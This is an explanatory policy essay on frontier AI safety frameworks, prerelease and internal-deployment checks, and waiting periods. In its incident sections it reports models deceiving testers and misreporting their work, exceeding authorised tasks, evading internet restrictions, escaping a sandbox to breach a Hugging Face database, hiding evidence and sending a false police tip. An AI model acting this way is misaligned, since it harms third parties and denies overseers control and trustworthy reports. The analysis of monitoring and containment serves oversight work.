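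The 2025 complaints about Google and OpenAI are harder to classify. Google DeepMind released its flagship model without a safety report, and the first version, published weeks later, gave few details. While they waited, outsiders couldn't tell whether the testing was late or only the report. California's law has since removed that uncertainty for the models it covers by requiring the report at or before release. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time, but this needn't have broken a rule either, because a company can meet a requirement to test before release with days of testing as well as months.

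In April 2025, OpenAI also had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model agree with almost anything users told it. Days earlier, an employee had boasted that this was the company's fastest update to that model line. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so excessive agreement wouldn't have crossed any of its thresholds, no matter how long OpenAI had tested the update.

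Z.ai is a clearer case of a missed commitment, because the promised step and its deadline were both explicit. The company signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, promising to publish a safety framework before the summit in France in February 2025. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared eight companies later that year, it found no public framework from Z.ai. It also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

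The Future of Life Institute also checked the five published frameworks against the European Code's call for measurable thresholds. Most thresholds were described in words, and for Anthropic and OpenAI it found no clear link between a threshold and a particular test or score. xAI did set numerical thresholds, under which its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. But xAI tied neither figure to a way the model could cause harm or to a safeguard. A model that lied in 45% of cases would pass, which suggests that a precise threshold is of little use unless someone has considered what level would be dangerous.

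### Decisions that changed after a test

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4 led the company to apply stronger safeguards. In its tests, the model was more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold, but it couldn't clearly rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. According to Obsolete, the main additions were stronger security against theft, classifiers that monitor questions and answers for dangerous content, and better detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

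Anthropic could add these safeguards at launch because it had started preparing them long before. In May 2024, about 8% of its employees were working on security or related areas, and the company expected the ASL-3 standard to change every aspect of employees' daily work. If it had waited for the test result, it would have had to either delay the release for a long time or release the model without the protection its policy required.

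The concern may have been unfounded. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer, the best available models didn't significantly improve novices' results, though the trial couldn't exclude a modest benefit. Anthropic didn't have those results in May. Given what it knew then, adding safeguards and releasing the model was a reasonable response to an inconclusive test, and it gave up much less than withholding the model would have.

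Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos, withholding it from general release for months in 2026, but this did not protect against theft of the model or harm during internal use.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because of the model's behaviour more than its abilities. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own testing the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

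The same training seems to have made the model better at finishing its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its instructions. A test that only counted completed tasks would have shown an improvement, so OpenAI needed to test separately how the model completed them.

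This is strong evidence that a prerelease test can stop a launch, even one the company had scheduled for the following month, but weaker evidence that the system works reliably. OpenAI hasn't published a score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach, so outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard to other models. Mint also reports that AISI found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI kept working on the underlying model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

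Neither the Opus 4 decision nor the GPT-6.1 decision depended on training compute. Under Anthropic's early policy, compute could affect when the company learned of a danger, but it wasn't meant to determine how the company responded.

### The threshold for faster AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

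Evaluators had been questioning Anthropic's evidence for months. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its finding on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had updated the threshold since its previous report.

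The August report put the acceleration at less than twofold, just short of the updated threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was slightly below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded twofold.

| Estimate of acceleration | Figure |
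|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| METR, from benchmark scores, November 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November 2026 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Less than 2" accurately described the central figure but gave readers little idea how close the company was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

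In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so someone who tested only released models would have seen a smaller speedup.

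METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A threshold in raw FLOP would still have covered large new models, but it would not have shown that progress had sped up. Checks required at set intervals of effective compute would have shown this by becoming more frequent.

The cause of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's threshold is met only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. METR thinks AI assistance probably accounts for most of the present acceleration, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that most of the help came from people working with AI rather than from fully autonomous work. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

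In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no comparable jump until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's may also have come from training models to reason, a year later. If so, progress might continue at the new rate without speeding up further. The public benchmark scores fit this account about as well as they fit METR's. METR also had internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two explanations.

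Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster. That risk is real, but it is a reason to show the evidence in confidence to a regulator, as well as to an evaluator whose report the company can redact.

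Relying on expectations let Anthropic act earlier, but it made the decision harder to check. The filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or using its models. Its policy calls for plans to record critical development work and monitor those records for threats from staff and AI systems, along with ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic also planned internal testing that would find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal for its biological weapons classifiers on 6 October,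 almost three months early and before it declared the threshold met. The policy's promises to delay depend on what competitors do. OpenAI released a new frontier model that same month, so Anthropic could hardly have shown that nobody would soon match it.

The reporting schedule also allows more growth in effective compute between reports as progress accelerates. At the normal rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows threefold in six months. At double the rate it grows ninefold, so it could increase more than fourfold before a report is due. A much more capable or riskier model may separately trigger an earlier analysis, but that depends on Anthropic's judgement.

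On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause went beyond what the threshold required, but it doesn't restrict Anthropic's own use of its models, and the acceleration that METR measured comes largely from that use. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research, which would address internal use more directly.

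## Incidents before release, and the earlier checks that followed

A company that pauses releases can still use its newest models internally. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that safety policies built around a check before release neglect this period of internal use. Crash tests and clinical trials suit cars and medicines because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. A check before release would suit AI equally well if most of the harm came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

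METR described three dangers that can arise before a model is released. Someone could steal a model and misuse it. Employees could use a powerful model in secret for their own ends. A model still in training or internal use could pursue aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end internal misuse by switching the model off, but stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. Developers therefore need to have security in place before training produces a model worth stealing, much as laboratories need containment before working with a dangerous pathogen. METR recommended that developers forecast their models' abilities, secure the weights, monitor internal use, and publish how they decide whether to train more capable models.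 At a minimum, they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

METR also conceded that predeployment tests can prevent many harms, such as the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction or criminals using a model for hacking. It considered these tests probably necessary, though not sufficient, and complained that the earlier measures got much less attention.

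### The 2026 incidents

When METR wrote this, the case rested mostly on reasoning about what could happen. By the end of 2026 there were several real examples.

One incident involved an unreleased OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the company told the model to share its results only on an internal channel. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for public submissions, and got around restrictions on its internet access to do so. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already used the method in their own entries, so the company could not take the information back, though the harm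 was slight.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks all of the model's work together, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

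OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case the next day, 21 July. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model were taking a hacking test without their usual guardrails. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted answers to the test. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

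In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated it. A policy could make such a warning sign a trigger in its own right, requiring staff who see a model get around a restriction to report it and pause the work.

The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to carry out a large review of its own records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights an evaluation in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had not noticed this before the review. In October, it published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies,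 and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of the models involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been on sale since October 2025 and sent a false tip to a police website on unsolved murders.

In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training that it was not supposed to have, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days.

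The French site Clubic reports in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* that in April contractors at a data-labelling firm gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, and kept that access for two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the breach, but learned about it only because an outsider reported it.

Anthropic had also left its biological weapons filters off for 11 months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people used these platforms, for some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had another model check all the exchanges, and manual review of the flagged conversations found no clearly worrying misuse. Both failures show that a model can have many users before, or apart from, any public release.

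These incidents are good evidence for METR's claim that misaligned behaviour and unauthorised access can happen before a model is released. None was a catastrophe, and the evidence that either problem could cause one at that stage is still indirect. None of the incidents is a clear example of an employee secretly using a model for private ends.

### Which trigger would have come first

For a new and much larger model, a compute interval is normally reached first, often in the early days of training. Testing usually starts next, followed by internal use and then release. The incidents don't all fit this order, and the companies haven't published the compute figures needed to be sure when the intervals were reached.

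| Incident | Release | Compute interval | Start of internal use | Start of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts its work publicly | Not yet due | Probably due earlier | Due earlier | Due earlier |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not yet due for the unreleased model | Probably due earlier | Unclear | Due earlier |
| False tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Passed months before | Passed months before, if it applied at all | Passed months before | Due again with each new test |
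| OpenAI model gains internet access in training | Not yet due | Possibly due earlier | Not yet due | Unclear |
| Contractors gain access to Mythos Preview | Not yet due | Probably due earlier | Due earlier | Due earlier |

A check tied to release would have come too late in every case except Haiku 4.5, where it had already taken place. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, weeks before the contractors got access, and had still not released it to the public by late June.

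An earlier trigger wouldn't necessarily have prevented the incidents, though. A compute interval determines when a test is due, and OpenAI's tests at the time didn't look for the behaviour that led its long-running model to post its work. Running them sooner, on a less capable checkpoint, would probably have found even less. In the Hugging Face case, things went wrong during the test itself, so an interval could have brought the danger forward.

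The start of testing is the trigger that best fits the incidents that happened during evaluations, provided that it requires the developer to have containment, monitoring and somebody with the authority to stop the test. Old models need these protections as well as new ones, because a new test can give an old model access or a task that it didn't have before. For the September incident, the same protections needed to be in place before training started.

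### When the test is the dangerous part

Thorough elicitation can make a test more dangerous, because the tools, extra time and removal of refusals it requires can also help a model that tries to break out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares such incidents to an aircraft crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't even passengers.

Outside testers face the same problem. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the institute's researchers stopped a test of Anthropic's Mythos after about an hour. Without specific instructions, the model had tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions, and tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

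A developer has to choose the containment before it knows the model's score, so it should prepare for a more capable model than it expects. The developer in the earlier example forecast a score of 50%, with a typical error of 8.2 points. If its containment is strong enough only for a model that scores 50%, there is an even chance that the model will be too capable for it. Preparing for a score of 66% would cut that chance to about 2%. Planned compute is a good enough guide to when a developer should take such precautions, because a few unnecessary ones do little harm.

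OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and regularly has teams of its strongest models try to escape the system, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It can also cut off its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports. These measures limit the damage when a test of a model's behaviour misses something.

Cutting an agent off from the internet also makes the test less realistic, and models already recognise many tests. A developer may therefore need to test twice, first in strict isolation to see whether the model tries to get out, and later with limited access to see how it behaves in conditions closer to real work. Isolation matters most in the first round, when the developer knows least about the model.

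### Reviews before internal use

In August, OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also began building safeguards earlier in development and rewriting its main safety policy. OpenAI attributed the changes to both the Hugging Face break-in and a wider tightening of standards.

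The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which gives a full argument, with evidence, that the risks are under control. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because each generation of models brings new abilities that make a rigorous case hard to build.

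By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. Once staff use the model for practical work and it has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the system. It monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

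This meets much of what METR asked for in 2025. It puts a serious check before internal use and gives the company a reason to hold a model back at that point. The main weakness is that OpenAI runs the reviews and decides whether the evidence is good enough. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the group will see each one. A review between stages also can't catch a change within a stage, such as staff giving an internal model new tools, so it works best alongside continuous monitoring.

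Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review before internal deployment. This adds an earlier check to Anthropic's policy, which requires a published analysis of an internal model only after the company finds that the model may pose significantly greater risks. The report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use. According to the Italian site Assodigitale, in *Anthropic completa Model 2 ma ne limita l’uso ai soli processi interni* (2026), Anthropic found no sign during the review that Model 2 was worse aligned than Mythos 5. But it didn't run its full set of tests, because it had no plans to release the model.

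A company can reasonably skip some tests on a model it doesn't release, such as how well a filter stops customers from misusing it. However, Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, which was internal, scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which was on sale. Model 2 therefore probably mattered more to the risk that AI research could accelerate out of control. If a company decides how much to test a model based on whether it plans to release it, the model that contributes most to developing its successors can receive the least testing.

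The UK AI Security Institute has also called for safety practices that cover development. Existing law gives outsiders little information. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but Transformer finds that a single science adviser reviews them and that their content doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks that even the Hugging Face break-in would seemingly not count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

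### Waiting periods

A waiting period addresses the use of an internal model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers need to slow down enough to keep the technology safe.

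The speed limit would be a period in which nobody could use a new frontier model to improve the next generation. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is starting with 14 and may increase the number, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The Business Times version of the report specifies that the 14 days start when training ends, and that the rule applies to each model that advances the frontier. Safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that under Amodei's proposal Congress would make the longer wait compulsory and a qualified agency could extend it.

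Suppose such a rule requires each model to wait w days before it can help build its successor. Even if building a model took no time, the cycle could repeat at most 365 / w times a year. During the wait, researchers still have the previous model. If they would work s times as fast with the new one, they need w days to do what they could have done in w / s days. The wait therefore delays them by w × (1 − 1/s) days.

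| Wait | Most cycles in a year | Cost per cycle if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Cost per cycle if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 15 days | 45 days |

The rule slows research only a little while each model is slightly more useful for research than the last, and much more if each one brings a large acceleration. This is attractive because regulators would not have to measure how close a company was to dangerous self-improvement, or keep adjusting a compute cap as algorithms improved. A 14-day wait would still allow 26 cycles a year in principle, so it is better seen as a trial of the method than as an effective limit.

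The longer period would also leave time for a proper evaluation. Fourteen days is half the 20 business days (four weeks) that the European Code treats as suitable for most tests. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 11 weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. A waiting period alone doesn't require anyone to test the model or act on the result, so a law should combine it with a review that must finish before research use begins.

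The exemption for safety research makes sense, since one purpose of the delay is to let people study the model. But much of this research can also advance capabilities. Better methods for finding a model's mistakes, for example, can help a developer train a more capable successor. A safer default here would be to follow Dean and Larsen's rule for compute, which counts such mixed work towards the limit on capabilities research.

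The starting point also needs a careful definition, because companies use checkpoints before training ends, and a developer that trained its models continuously might never reach a clear end. Someone has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", too. Two modest updates could fall outside the rule even if one model with the same total gain would be covered.

Anna Wang's scheme gives the wait a more definite start. A fixed waiting period begins when the company files a fingerprint of a checkpoint with an auditor. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the checkpoint file. Changing even one of the model's weights produces a different string, and nobody can work out the weights from it. If a company files a fingerprint on 1 March under a 60-day rule, it may use that checkpoint for research from 30 April. The auditor can later recalculate the fingerprint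 of the model in use and compare it with the one on file.

This proves that the checkpoint existed on the filing date and that the company did not swap in a different one later, but not that the company left the checkpoint alone in the meantime. To check that, the auditor would need records of what the company's chips were doing, such as the compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose. The scheme also needs a rule for further fine-tuning, because any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. A strict rule would restart the clock after every trivial update, while a lenient one would let a company file an early checkpoint and then improve it.

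### Checking that a company has waited

Unlike a release, a delay in using a model isn't visible to outsiders, so Anthropic's 14-day wait and its training delay depend largely on trust for now. A company under commercial pressure could make an exception or interpret "safety research" broadly, and the public might never find out.

The usual response is to put independent evaluators inside the company. Anthropic agreed in October to outside assessment by METR. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on the study, assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to staff. This access could show what happens during training, unlike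 a test just before launch.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of the process. OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

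The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in shows why time matters too. The three outside researchers had six days on site, over three visits, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Limited access is still more useful for some questions than for others. Finding out whether a model has hidden aims may take months of research by people free to follow any lead. Checking whether a company used a particular checkpoint during a particular fortnight is a much narrower task, and an auditor could do it with complete computing records. The auditor would need to know that the records were complete, which is a good reason for the law to require record-keeping before it requires the wait.

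A legal duty also raises the question of who controls the regulator. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has much to say about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects leading companies to write the rules and shut out smaller rivals. That worry has less force against a waiting period that applies only to frontier models, because a start-up well behind the frontier would not have to wait. His objection about officials is a good argument for fixing the period in law and requiring an agency to give public reasons and allow an appeal whenever it extends it.

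### What a training delay buys

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

Much of the difference probably comes from work that continues during the delay. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, so it may start the run in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Competitors are also still developing their own models. If a rival would have reached the same abilities soon afterwards, a delay at one company can postpone those abilities by no more than the time the rival was behind.

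Anthropic also defends the delay on security grounds. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. METR had argued that a developer should secure its weights before it trains a more powerful model. This delay comes before training, when better security can protect the new model from the start. The number of issues doesn't show how serious they were, so it is weak evidence of how much safer the company became. But even two days' delay in dangerous capabilities could be worthwhile if the company spent the six weeks closing the gaps that a thief would have used.

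Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may set Anthropic back and still make little difference to the field. A compulsory delay for every leading developer would have a larger effect, and each would lose less ground to the others. It still wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than six to 12 months.

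### Delaying release but not internal use

Some delays could increase the risk that a misaligned AI, or a small group of people who control an AI, takes over. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that governments and companies shouldn't delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument for earlier checks starts with a company using a new model internally to build a more capable one. If the first model is misaligned and does most of the research, it can shape the aims of its successor. By the time the company tests the successor for release, the harm may already be built in, and the successor may be able to pass the tests or influence the decision. Checking the first model before the company uses it for research can still prevent this.

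A long delay in public release leaves everyone outside the company with weaker models. Outside researchers can't study the newest systems, the public and lawmakers don't see what they can do, and defenders can't use them to protect themselves. Power also becomes more concentrated in the company with the better model. Giving access to selected partners helps but, according to the post, is a poor substitute for wide use.

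The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 impose most of their requirements when a company releases a model or sells it on the European market, and far fewer when the company only uses the model internally. A company can therefore avoid most of the requirements by not releasing a model, as long as the model is valuable enough for internal use. Model 2 shows that a company can find a powerful model worth having without selling it. It doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the rules, and there are other plausible reasons for keeping that model internal.

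AI Futures Notes acknowledges several counterarguments. Delaying release probably reduces near-term misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also keeps the newest models away from rival developers, who could use them for research or distil them. The post considers this access perhaps the biggest drawback of public release. A government that learns to delay releases may also find it easier to delay internal use later. The author presents the conclusion as tentative, and thought catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models was quite low.

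The case against delay is much stronger for takeover than for misuse. If a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, keeping it from the public reduces the number of people who can try, whatever the company does internally. The case is also weaker when the company's own models contribute little to research, because holding back a release for two months then does little to widen the gap. METR found that AI assistance probably accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, which makes the concern more pressing than it would have been a year earlier.

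The post suggests that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, reversing the usual order. This would give outsiders time to find problems while the stakes were lower. It wouldn't work for a model too dangerous to release, and the post notes that such a model might also be too dangerous to train.

A waiting period on research use can also narrow the gap between internal and public models without requiring a release first, but it doesn't close the gap when releases are paused too. Under Anthropic's November measures, the company can use a finished frontier model to develop its successors after 14 days, while the public has to wait until the company's filters against misuse improve, with no fixed date. The training delay limits how far ahead the next internal model can get, but only until the training run begins. To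 keep the gap from growing after that, Anthropic would have to make the wait for research use about as long as the wait for release.
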